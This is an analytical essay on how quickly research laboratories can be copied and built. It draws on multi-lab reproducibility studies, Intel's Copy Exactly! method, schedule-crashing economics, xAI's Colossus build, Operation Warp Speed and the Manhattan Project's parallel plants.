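Some methods are easier to copy than others. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compares ways of breaking up mouse mammary tissue. The published fast methods released very few of one cell type the team wanted, and the team thought these methods would be hard to use without every detail from the people who developed them. A gentle overnight method worked reliably. Someone planning a hundred copies of a laboratory might sensibly choose the slower method, even though it makes every experiment take longer.

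Another group of laboratories had similar trouble with worms. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for around three weeks, so researchers use it to look for drugs that slow ageing. In 2013 the US government set up a programme in which laboratories in California, New Jersey and Oregon test the same drugs. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three teams spent the first year matching their protocols. They bought the same batches of agar, the jelly the worms live on, and the same model of incubator. They also coordinated their sterilisation methods and had to agree on when a worm counts as dead.

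Some of the differences were in record-keeping. The laboratories recorded the day of death in slightly different ways. *A long journey to reproducible results* (Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips, 2017), written by the leaders of the three teams, adds that one laboratory counted a worm's age from hatching and the others from when the egg was laid. The teams eventually wrote hundreds of pages of standard procedures, according to the University of Oregon.

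Aligning the laboratories' methods worked. Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, measured the lifespans of 22 strains of worm, with three trials of at least 105 worms per strain in each laboratory. On average, the laboratories' results didn't differ at all, although some strains lived longer in one place than another. Results varied surprisingly widely within each laboratory, where repeating a trial a month later could change the result as much as switching species. In Driscoll and colleagues' update, which covers more than 231,000 worms, differences between laboratories account for 2% of the variation in lifespan and differences within them for about 15%. Scientists at the three sites still talk every week to keep their methods aligned.

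In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five American research centres tested cancer drugs on a line of human breast cells. All five received identical cells, drugs and growth medium. They tested eight drugs at nine doses and took measurements after 72 hours, according to *GRcalculator*, an online tool that holds the data. HMS LINCS, the Harvard centre in the group, reports that their measurements of how sensitive the cells were to a drug still differed by up to 200-fold.

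One cause was that some centres counted cells under a microscope, while others estimated the number by measuring ATP, a molecule that carries energy in living cells. If a drug halves the number of cells but the survivors swell and hold twice as much ATP, the microscope count shows a strong effect and the ATP test shows none. The size of such errors depends on the drug and the cells, so a centre can't fix them with a single correction. Niepel and colleagues found that factors like this, whose effect changes with the biology, caused the most trouble.

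| Case | Laboratories | Main causes found | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting breast cells | 2 | Stirring or rocking the tissue | More than a year |
| Worm lifespans | 3 | Materials, rules for recording age and death | About a year |
| Drug responses | 5 | Ways of counting cells, data analysis | Up to about two years |

The made-up schedule in the first section allowed three months for validation and the first trusted result. If that step took a year, the whole project would take 30 months instead of 21. A year is probably too pessimistic for most laboratories, since scientists are more likely to write papers about methods that gave them trouble. All three cases also began with laboratories that had developed their own habits, whereas a planned copy can adopt the original laboratory's habits from the start.

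Later copies should go faster, because someone only has to discover once that stirring matters. HMS LINCS reports that staff first trained in the drug protocol two years after the study began got results indistinguishable from the earlier ones. This is good evidence that written procedures and training work, though these staff probably had the advantage of working in the original laboratory.

Much of the training can also happen during construction, as it did for the Rapidus engineers at IBM. If a new laboratory's staff can already match the original's results in the original building, any mismatch after the move must come from the new building, its equipment or its supplies, which makes the cause much easier to find.

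### Intel's "Copy Exactly!"

Chipmakers have even more details to match, because each wafer goes through about a thousand steps. Intel used to let the engineers at a new factory choose newer machines or improve individual steps, provided the output met the same targets. McDonald (1998) reports in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that new factories therefore started with a lower yield of working chips and took a long time to catch up. Engineers had made so many changes at once that they couldn't easily tell which one had lowered the yield.

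Under "Copy Exactly!", Intel copies everything that might affect the process, down to fine details of the machines, chemicals and pipework. Engineers may depart from the original only if copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Air pressure, for example, falls with altitude, so engineers can't copy it at a factory on higher ground and have to compensate for the difference.

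Engineers then compare the copy with the original in stages. They first check the inputs, such as gas purity and machine settings, and then what each machine does to a wafer, such as how thick a film it deposits. Next come electrical tests on finished wafers, and finally yield. If the films match but the electrical tests don't, the earlier checks must have missed the cause. A research laboratory could do the same by checking its water and temperatures, then each instrument on a standard sample, and only then a complete experiment.

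McDonald reports that factories copied this way started at about the same yield as the original. In a made-up example, suppose 60% of the original factory's chips work, while a looser copy starts at 30% and gains five percentage points a month. The looser copy takes six months to catch up and loses 1.75 months of normal output in the meantime.

Exact copying delays improvements. An engineer with a better idea must persuade a committee from all the factories, and the factories then make the change together. If this delays a 5% increase in output by nine months, the factory loses 0.45 months of output, so exact copying is still well worth it. If the improvement would have raised output by 20%, the loss is 1.8 months and the advantage of exact copying disappears. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) models the same trade-off, in which a change can improve a process but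 also sets back the staff's understanding of it.

Research laboratories usually have more to gain from improvements than mature factories, and their experiments change all the time. They could still keep fixed the parts that every experiment shares, such as the measuring instruments, stock solutions and data formats. Keeping them fixed gets harder with time, because instrument makers replace old models and reagent suppliers change their recipes.

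### How much robots help

Robots should make copying easier, because a robot running the same program moves a pipette the same way in every laboratory. People are one source of variation. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* compared results across several laboratories and found that reproducibility varied with how much handling and scoring people did by hand.

The worm laboratories tried automation themselves. In *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* (2019), Banse, Lucanic and colleagues put plates of worms on flatbed document scanners and took a picture every hour. Software counted a worm as dead when it stopped moving. The table compares the scanner results with those from the laboratories' earlier trials, in which people prodded the worms with a wire.

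| Share of all variation in lifespan | By hand | Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Between laboratories, untreated worms | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Within laboratories, untreated worms | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Between laboratories, drug trials | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Within laboratories, drug trials | 8.8% | 8.3% |

For untreated worms, the scanners made results more consistent within each laboratory but not between laboratories. In the drug trials, the laboratories agreed less than before, mainly because some strains lived longer at one site than at another. This may be partly because people still raised the worms, prepared the plates and moved the worms by hand for the first five days of adult life. The manual and scanner trials also took place at different times, so other conditions may have changed.

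Automation didn't save much work either, because someone had to spend an hour or two per scanner checking the software's decisions. The programme has since gone back to scoring most trials by hand.

Chemists have had more success. Rauschen and colleagues (2024), in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, wrote chemical recipes as computer code, with about 50 lines per reaction. Robots in Glasgow and Vancouver then ran the same recipes and made the same three final compounds. This is encouraging because the robots had different designs. But making the right compound is easier than getting the same measurement, and a pure chemical varies much less than a living worm.

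Automated laboratories need their own kind of tacit knowledge. Bai and colleagues hope to reduce this need by sharing their agents' saved programs for other laboratories to reuse. But the programs won't include conditions that nobody has noticed. If a reaction depends on a trace substance in the original laboratory's water, it will fail in a copy whose water lacks that substance, even if the code runs correctly.

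### Novices with AI advisers

Human teachers might matter less if an AI could coach beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory in summer 2025. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. They attempted biology tasks that together made up a longer workflow.

The workflow was completed by 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Across the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

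AI made a much bigger difference when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. This contrast fits Collins's view that a person can have all the information and still lack the skill. The contrast is weaker evidence about the future, because AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025. An AI that watches through a camera could also correct how a beginner handles the equipment, which is hard to do in a text conversation. A new laboratory would also normally hire trained technicians, who may benefit more from AI advice than novices do.

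### Errors that every copy shares

Copies that agree perfectly can all be wrong. Thioflavin T, a yellow dye, was the best of the ten compounds in the 2017 worm study and lengthened life in five of the six strains tested, but on the scanners it shortened life in five of the six. Banse and colleagues suspected the scanner lamps, which lit the plates every 15 minutes. When they fitted filters to block the blue light, the dye lengthened life again in most strains. The light had probably turned the dye into something toxic.

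All three laboratories had the same kind of scanner, so adding a fourth would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a measurement has an error b that every copy shares, an error d that changes from day to day and between laboratories, and an error r that changes with every run. The typical error of the average is

√(b² + d²/D + r²/N)

where N is the number of runs and D is the number of laboratory-days, counting two laboratories on the same day as two. The table uses 3% for b and 10% each for d and r.

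| Experiment | Laboratory-days | Runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 100 runs in one laboratory on one day | 1 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 100 runs in one laboratory over ten days | 10 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 100 runs in ten laboratories on one day | 10 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 runs in ten laboratories over 100 days | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.0% |

Ten laboratories can reach in one day the precision that one reaches in ten days, provided they have already learned to match each other's results. But adding laboratories cannot bring the error below the 3% they all share. The consecutive batches that regulators expect from a medicine plant have the same limit, because a biased test will pass every batch.

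The best remedy is to have at least one laboratory measure the same thing in a different way. This goes against exact copying, and the two methods will sometimes disagree for reasons nobody can find. For example, another compound, alpha-ketoglutarate, lengthened the lives of *C. elegans* worms in the trials scored by hand but not in those that used scanners. Banse and colleagues tried filtering the light and making the compound less acidic, but neither explained the difference.

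## What a faster schedule costs

Getting two laboratories to agree can take a year, and the building work, permits and deliveries before that often take longer. A client can pay to shorten many of these steps. Project planners use the term "crashing" for spending extra on steps along the critical path to finish the whole project sooner.

### How to crash a schedule

*Acceleration of construction projects* (2024), by the construction-disputes consultancy HKA, lists ways to speed up building work, such as overtime, more workers and doing jobs in a different order. Tired people make mistakes, so a second daily shift saves less than half the time, and night work costs more. Adding workers also has limits, because only a few electricians can work in one corridor at once and concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength.

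A client can also start building before the design is finished. Suppose that starting the fit-out three months early brings a 20% chance of a late design change that requires two months of rework. The client gains 2.6 months on average. If starting six months early brings an 80% chance of four months of rework, the average gain is 2.8 months, so the second three months of overlap add only 0.2 months.

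Ordering instruments before the design is final is often worth the risk. If a $500,000 mass spectrometer has a 10% chance of being the wrong model, the expected loss from ordering it early is $50,000, or less if it can be resold. Ordering an air handler made for one building is riskier because it would be harder to resell.

If a step might fail, the client can pay for several versions of it at once. If each version has a 50% chance of failure, two versions both fail 25% of the time and three all fail 12.5% of the time. Each extra version costs as much as the one before but reduces the chance of total failure by only half as much. It helps even less if all the versions share a flaw.

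The made-up laboratory from the first section, which takes 21 months, shows how these costs add up. Suppose the client can shorten the fit-out by up to three months for $1 million a month, speed up instrument delivery for $2 million per month saved, and shorten installation and software by one month for $2.5 million.

| Month saved | Steps shortened | Cost | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fit-out | $1 million | 20 months |
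| Second | Fit-out | $1 million | 19 months |
| Third | Installation and software | $2.5 million | 18 months |
| Fourth | Fit-out and instrument delivery | $3 million | 17 months |

The client shortens the cheapest critical step first. Once the fit-out is two months shorter, instrument delivery is also on the critical path, and cutting a month from both costs $3 million. Installation comes after both, so cutting a month from it instead saves the same time for $2.5 million.

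In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) showed how a computer could do this for large engineering projects, using each job's normal and rushed times and costs.

Finishing sooner also saves money on rent, managers and staff waiting to start. The Project Management Institute's *Linear programming* points out that these savings can pay for crashing several steps. If they come to $1.5 million a month, the cheapest schedule in the example is 19 months. Cutting the first two months saves more than it costs, but cutting another two would raise the total cost.

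### A simple cost curve

A rough formula for the cost of hurrying beyond the cheapest schedule is

C = C₀ (T₀/T)^k

where C₀ is the cost at the normal duration T₀, and C is the cost of finishing in the shorter time T. The exponent k sets how steeply the cost rises. For small changes, finishing 1% sooner costs about k% more. The table applies the formula to a laboratory that costs $40 million, like Carnegie Mellon's, and normally takes 24 months.

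| Duration | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $40 million | $40 million |
| 12 months | $80 million | $160 million |
| 6 months | $160 million | $640 million |

The formula underestimates the cost of very short schedules, because it implies that a client with enough money could build a laboratory in a day. If nine of the 24 months can't be shortened at all, the client has to cut the other 15 to three to finish in 12. Applied to those 15 months alone, the formula gives a fivefold rise in cost if k is 1 and a 25-fold rise if k is 2.

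### What economists have measured

In research published in 1971, the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues asked companies how much more it would have cost to develop particular products sooner. Costs generally rose more and more steeply as the time shrank. In this and similar research, the estimated increase is mostly 1–2% for each 1% of time saved, which makes k roughly 1 to 2. These estimates come mainly from product development, so they are only a loose guide to the cost of buildings.

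Some firms are both faster and cheaper. Mansfield later compared about 200 Japanese and American firms in *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (1988). The Japanese firms had a large advantage in time and cost when they built on technology from outside the firm, but apparently none when they used their own. Rapidus similarly saved time by starting with IBM's process.

Management researchers call the extra cost of hurrying a time-compression diseconomy. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, in *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, looked for it in 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found it in only 12% of them. They estimate that finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million on average.

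This doesn't contradict Mansfield if most of the projects were running slower than their cheapest schedule, like the made-up laboratory at 21 months. But well-managed projects tend to be both quick and cheap, so the estimate may partly reflect good management, and paying to speed up a badly managed project might not save anything.

Surveys of how long plants take to complete give an idea of the normal duration T₀. Thomas Mayer's 1960 survey of American companies found an average of 21 months between the decision to invest and completion. In *The Facts About Time*, Koeva Brooks (2000) used newspaper and trade journal articles to measure how long new plants took. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) is a much larger and more recent study of projects in India, from steelworks to irrigation canals.

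| Survey | Projects | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer | American industrial investments | 21 months on average |
| Koeva Brooks | New plants | About 24 months on average in most industries |
| Fernandes and Rigato | 42,691 completed projects in India | Median 30 months, average 43 |

The Indian figures cover the time from announcement to completion and include railways and other slow public works. A tenth of the projects took ten years or more.

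Koeva Brooks found that larger plants generally didn't take longer to build. In India, a project that cost 1% more took 0.18% longer, so one that cost ten times as much took about 1.5 times as long. By either finding, splitting one big laboratory into ten small ones would save at most about a third of the time.

Fernandes and Rigato also tested whether companies can choose how fast they build. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some banks to set aside more money against bad loans, so they had less to lend. Companies that depended on those banks started fewer projects but finished their existing ones sooner. A company with one standard deviation more exposure to the audits started about 7.5% fewer projects and was 6% more likely to complete an ongoing one in any given period.

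The companies probably built faster after the audits because a half-built plant earns nothing, and a company short of credit wants its money back quickly. They could evidently have built faster before the audits but hadn't found it worthwhile. Still, a change of only 6% is weak evidence about what would happen if someone tried to halve the schedule. Fernandes and Rigato also mention the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a planned $35 million to $63 million.

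### The Memphis data centre

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre for training AI models, in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the site's 100,000 AI chips, reported that building the facility and the computer took 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

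xAI didn't start with empty land. It moved into a former Electrolux factory, and MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, from the city's utility company, describes an existing gas main and a water main with spare capacity. The 122 days are close to the 127 that AMP2, the small automated laboratory at Pacific Northwest, took from contract to commissioning in an existing room.

The factory's substation could supply only 8 megawatts, about a twentieth of the 150 that xAI wanted for the first phase. Colossus therefore began operating in mid-2024 on those 8 megawatts and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* (2025). The full 150 megawatts of grid power arrived on 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Without the turbines, most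 of the chips would have sat idle for much of those ten months or so.

xAI's grid connection was slow but cheap. Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* reports that xAI pledged $24 million for a new substation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical AI data centre at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $4.5 billion for 150 megawatts, so the substation was about 0.5% of the cost of a typical data centre that size. xAI also had to wait for a study of the effect on the grid, work on a transmission line and approval from the regional power supplier's board.

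xAI also moved quickly at its second Memphis site. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that it took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable projects by other companies took about 15. Again xAI chose an existing building, this time close to a gas power station and a very large substation, according to MLGW (2025).

Other people may bear some of the burden of this speed. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the gas turbines xAI uses across the state line in Mississippi. A judge has refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*), but xAI could still win.

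A data centre is also easier to build quickly than a laboratory. Colossus consists mostly of identical racks, so technicians can repeat the same installation thousands of times. Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab had only about 200 instruments, but of more than 130 kinds. It opened about a year after construction was due to finish.

### Paying for vaccine factories before the trials ended

The US government took a different kind of risk with Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine programme it announced in May 2020. Companies usually wait for trial results before they make a vaccine on a large scale, but according to WGCU News (2021), much of the programme's money went on preparing to manufacture vaccines that might not work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) puts total commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020, including development and distribution.

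Suppose a vaccine factory costs $500 million, the vaccine has a 50% chance of working, and building early saves nine months. If the factory can't be used for anything else, the average loss is $250 million, or about $28 million for each month saved. That is very cheap for a government facing a pandemic, but probably not for a company developing a new paint.

The programme saved a lot of time. Americans received the first doses outside trials on 14 December 2020, seven months after the announcement. One company took three weeks to review its mid-stage trial data and start preparing the final trial, which it said might normally take six months.

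Production was slower. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. GAO found several causes:

- Most vaccine plants were already busy before the pandemic, and there weren't enough plants to fill and seal the vials.
- One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.
- Skilled staff were scarce, so the programme asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two plants.

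The government gave 18 supply contracts priority, so suppliers had to fill those orders before ordinary ones. This helped the vaccine makers but made other customers wait longer. Army engineers also oversaw projects to expand production of goods such as glass vials, which increased the total supply but took time.

The vaccine makers, like BioNTech in Marburg, could also convert existing plants and bring in trained people from other products, which a new laboratory might not be able to do.

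### Whether money is the limit

The largest technology companies could easily afford many more laboratories. The 2026 spending plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to about $740 billion, or roughly $2 billion a day. The table compares this spending with the prices of three facilities from earlier sections.

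| Facility | Price | Time for the four companies to spend as much | Number one year's spending would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab | $40 million | 28 minutes | 18,500 |
| Maple Grove pilot plant | $132 million | 94 minutes | 5,600 |
| NanoIC chip prototyping line | About $2.9 billion | 34 hours | About 250 |

Even if halving the schedule made each cloud lab four times as expensive, a year's spending would buy about 4,600 of them. Those labs would need more than 900,000 instruments, far more than manufacturers could deliver in a year. Money may well be the main limit on building a few dozen laboratories, but a shortage of instruments and people is more likely to be the limit on building thousands.

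The companies also need a reason to spend the money on laboratories. They build data centres because they expect to sell the computing power or use it themselves. A laboratory's discoveries may take years to earn anything, and some of the benefit goes to competitors. Governments and charities can pay for research that companies won't, but their budgets for it are much smaller. The National Science Foundation is giving cloud labs $380 million over four years, an amount the four companies spend in about four and a half hours.

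The boom in data centres can also make laboratories harder to build. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the cost of a typical AI data centre goes on things other than computers, such as the building, electrical equipment, cooling and construction labour. Laboratories need many of the same things. Large transformers have often taken two years or more to arrive, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. A chipmaking research line that needs an extreme ultraviolet machine also has to join the same queue as the factories that make AI chips.

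An ordinary laboratory needs far less power than a data centre and only a small crew of electricians, so a rich client could outbid a data centre for both. If thousands of clients did this at once, they would mostly drive up wages and delay the data centres. If the clients were AI companies, many of the delayed data centres would be theirs.

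## The Manhattan Project's parallel plants

During the Second World War the US government could order manufacturers to serve its projects first, so it didn't have to outbid other customers. It used this power heavily for the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. People often cite the project as a precedent for spending money to save time by building several plants at once. The Army set up an office to run it in August 1942, and President Roosevelt approved full-size plants on 28 December. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, about two and a half years later.

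The hardest part was making enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, so a plant has to enrich it, or raise that share. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, so a reactor has to make it.

### Betting on several routes

In May 1942 a committee of leading scientists compared four ways to produce fissile material. They couldn't choose among them, so they recommended pursuing all four, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy.

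Each of the four methods had a serious weakness. Electromagnetic separation had enriched some uranium, but only in tiny amounts. Gaseous diffusion rested on sound theory but had not yet enriched any. The centrifuge had received much of the early money, but its parts kept failing. A reactor could in principle make plutonium from ordinary uranium, but nobody had ever run one. Officials had already looked at a fifth method, thermal diffusion, and put it aside.

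In November General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his advisers dropped the centrifuge and took the three remaining methods straight to full scale. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plants to make plutonium, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, William Wilcox compared Groves's choice of method to betting on four horses that had never run a race.

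The Army put the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Y-12 used electromagnetic separation, K-25 used gaseous diffusion, and S-50, a late addition, used thermal diffusion. Oak Ridge also had X-10, a pilot reactor for the three full-size plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The costs in the table come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and include running the plants until the end of 1945. The workforce figures are approximate.

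| Site | Construction began | First operation | Months | Cost | Peak workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | February 1943 | January 1944, after a failed start in 1943 | 11 | $478 million | 22,000 (mostly operators) |
| X-10 | February 1943 | November 1943 | 9 | $27 million | 1,500 (operators) |
| K-25 | June 1943 | By March 1945 | Up to 21 | $512 million | 25,000 (builders) |
| Hanford | August 1943 | September 1944 | 13 | $390 million | 45,000 (builders) |
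| S-50 | Summer 1944 | By winter 1944–45 | Under 8 | $16 million | – |

The whole project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The National Park Service rounds this to $2 billion, or over $30 billion in 2023 dollars. That is about one and a half times the cost of a large modern chip factory, or two weeks of the four technology companies' planned spending for 2026.

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, received only 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80% went to the plants that produced fissile material. He and Brookings both draw on the official history by Hewlett and Anderson (1962), *The New World, 1939-1946*.

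### Parallel routes and identical copies

Parallel routes use different methods to reach the same goal, which protects against the failure of any one method. Identical copies repeat one method to get more output. The table compares three plants using different methods with three copies of the same plant. It assumes that each method has a 50% chance of working, as in the earlier example of paying for several versions of a risky step, and that a plant makes one unit of material a year if its method works. It also assumes that the different methods succeed or fail independently, while the copies either all work or all fail.

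| | Three routes | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting at least one unit a year | 87.5% | 50% |
| Chance of getting three units a year | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average output | 1.5 units | 1.5 units |

A government that is afraid of getting nothing should try several different routes. A government that needs all three units, or anyone whose method is already known to work, should build copies of a single route. Testing the routes first and then copying the best would cost the least, but the Manhattan Project didn't have time for that, so it tested and copied at the same time.

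The copies at Y-12 were "racetracks", large rings of magnets and vacuum tanks. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first racetrack, with 96 tanks, start by July and that contractors deliver 500 tanks by the end of the year. That summer Los Alamos warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as previously estimated. Groves then agreed to double the size of Y-12, although no racetrack had run yet. By the winter of 1944–45 the plant had nine first-stage racetracks and three smaller ones that enriched the uranium further. Engineers put improved parts into some of the later racetracks, so they weren't all identical.

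Copies can also protect against ordinary breakdowns. When Groves shut the first racetrack in December 1943, the second was nearly ready to take over, but it had many of the same electrical faults and ran only sporadically. The first four racetracks didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

Hanford's reactors, B, D and F, were copies too, but DuPont built them one after another. In July 1944, B was almost complete, D was half built, and work on F had not begun. B started up in September, D in December and F the following February, so the operators of the later two could learn from B's problems.

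The competing methods of enriching uranium ended up as stages of one process. None of the plants could produce enough highly enriched uranium alone in time, so in 1945 S-50 and K-25 did some of the early enrichment and Y-12 did the rest. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used uranium from Oak Ridge, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from Hanford.

Some of the backups weren't needed. The project spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water, in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors didn't work well. The graphite worked, and the project used little of the heavy water during the war. The plants were still a reasonable precaution, since they cost only 1.4% of the budget.

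### First place in every queue

Wartime manufacturers had to fill orders according to government priority ratings. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army office that ran the project, describes keeping an unremarkable overall rating to avoid attracting attention. From September 1942 it could also give any urgent order the highest rating, AAA, without the usual detailed justification. In early 1943 it needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had a better rating than the project's, so the District used an AAA rating to put its order first.

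From October 1944 to February 1945, the project received $9 million of the $22 million in AAA ratings, compared with $5 million for the rest of the Army. It could also get orders that set exactly what a factory would make next. When a maker of blowers for K-25 fell behind, the government moved about 300 machinists from the company's main plant to the plant making the blowers.

A top priority rating stopped being useful when too many orders had it. In 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago held more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project, and each contractor insisted that its own order was the most important, so the Army had to schedule almost the whole factory's production for about a year. A crash programme to build laboratories could easily have the same problem with an instrument that only one company makes.

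Copper was so scarce that even the project couldn't get enough for Y-12's magnets without disrupting the production of shells. The Army instead borrowed silver, which also conducts electricity very well, from the US Treasury. It first estimated that it needed 6,000 tons but eventually borrowed about 14,700.

The project also bought or borrowed about 4,000 used machine tools, in addition to the 5,000 it got new. In early 1944 Los Alamos wanted 70 tools that manufacturers would take four to six months to deliver. The Army found them at an aircraft factory that was losing its contracts and stationed an officer there so that nobody else could take them.

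### Building before the design was ready

At Y-12, builders broke ground on 18 February 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. Soon the engineers couldn't produce drawings fast enough to keep up with construction. Groves insisted on freezing the design while physicists at Berkeley kept looking for improvements. According to Y-12's own history, workers could add these improvements after installing the equipment. Adding improvements later lets a project start early without giving up every new idea, but it works only for parts that are easy to replace.

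Experienced companies did most of the work. Y-12 had five main contractors, including General Electric, which supplied the electrical equipment, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company that ran the plant. According to Y-12's history, the Army chose them because they were among the best in their fields. Tennessee Eastman hired and trained almost 5,000 people while the first building was still under construction. DuPont took on Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee and transferred people from its explosives work.

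The project faced nothing like today's environmental reviews, and its secrecy kept the public from objecting. The government took about 59,000 acres for Oak Ridge, and some 3,000 residents left within weeks. At Hanford many landowners went to court over the price of their land, and the Army settled with them because it valued time more than money.

Secrecy also slowed some of the work. Los Alamos had to buy its supplies through a roundabout system that hid its work, which caused delays. When the government restricted rail traffic in the winter of 1944–45, it couldn't give a secret project a blanket exemption, so the Army had to get each of the project's rail cars through separately.

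### Shorted magnets, missing barriers and a stalled reactor

The Manhattan Project built Y-12 at full scale without first running a pilot plant, so the faults appeared in the production plant. In late 1943 tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets pulled equipment out of line. Rust and dirt in the cooling oil then short-circuited the magnet coils, and Groves had to send them back to the manufacturer for cleaning. A pilot plant would probably have revealed many of these faults, but building and running one first would have taken time.

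K-25's gaseous diffusion process needed huge amounts of a barrier material full of microscopic holes, and nobody could make it well enough. Builders started on the main plant in September 1943 anyway. In 1944 the material was still unreliable, and even the British, who had first championed the method, gave up on it. The barriers were in place by the following winter. If they had never worked, the Army would have had a two-million-square-foot plant with no obvious use.

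These delays led Groves to reconsider thermal diffusion. In spring 1944 the head of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, pointed out that the Navy was already building a small thermal diffusion plant in Philadelphia. Groves ordered one about 21 times as large for Oak Ridge and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. The new plant, S-50, could use steam from K-25's nearly finished power station. It took longer than 90 days, but it cost less than 1% of the whole project. Groves could build it only because the Navy had kept working on a method that the Army's advisers had rejected.

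At Hanford, reactor B started up normally just after midnight on 27 September 1944. A few hours later its power began to fall, and by the evening of the next day it had stopped. The reactor was producing xenon, a gas that absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain the chain reaction.

DuPont's engineers had saved the project by being cautious. They had built 2,004 fuel tubes instead of the 1,500 in the original design, although some scientists complained that this was excessive. Loading the extra tubes with fuel made the reaction strong enough to overcome the xenon. Without the spare tubes, two more reactors of the same design would have stalled too.

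Hanford also benefited from a pilot plant, X-10. According to the Manhattan District, X-10 made plutonium for research and trained staff for Hanford. Its chemists found that one planned step in purifying plutonium worked badly, and DuPont changed the Hanford plants accordingly. X-10 did not reveal the xenon problem because it ran at much lower power than the Hanford reactors.

X-10's first plutonium also showed, in July 1944, that one of the planned bomb designs wouldn't work with plutonium from a reactor. This gave Los Alamos two months to reorganise before reactor B started. X-10 cost about 7% as much as Hanford, so it was probably one of the project's best investments.

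### How Los Alamos got its equipment

Los Alamos was quicker to set up than any of the big plants except perhaps S-50. Groves and Oppenheimer chose the site, a boys' school, in November 1942, and scientists began arriving the following March. According to the physicist Henry Smyth's official report of 1945, workers laid the bottom piece of the magnet for the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, on 14 April, and the first experiment took place in early July. The machine thus took less than three months to assemble and put to use.

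But the cyclotron came from Harvard, and other universities supplied three more particle accelerators. Moving them to New Mexico put them to more urgent use but didn't add to the country's experimental capacity. The scientists also came from other laboratories, and many had been doing other war research. A government could do the same today for one or two urgent problems, but it couldn't multiply all its laboratories this way.

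### What the speed cost

In November 1941 a committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion, 10 to 20 times as much. This comparison is a little unfair, because the $1 billion includes running the plants and the committee couldn't have known how many the Army would build. In RAND's later study of pioneer plants, by contrast, the earliest estimates were about half the final cost.

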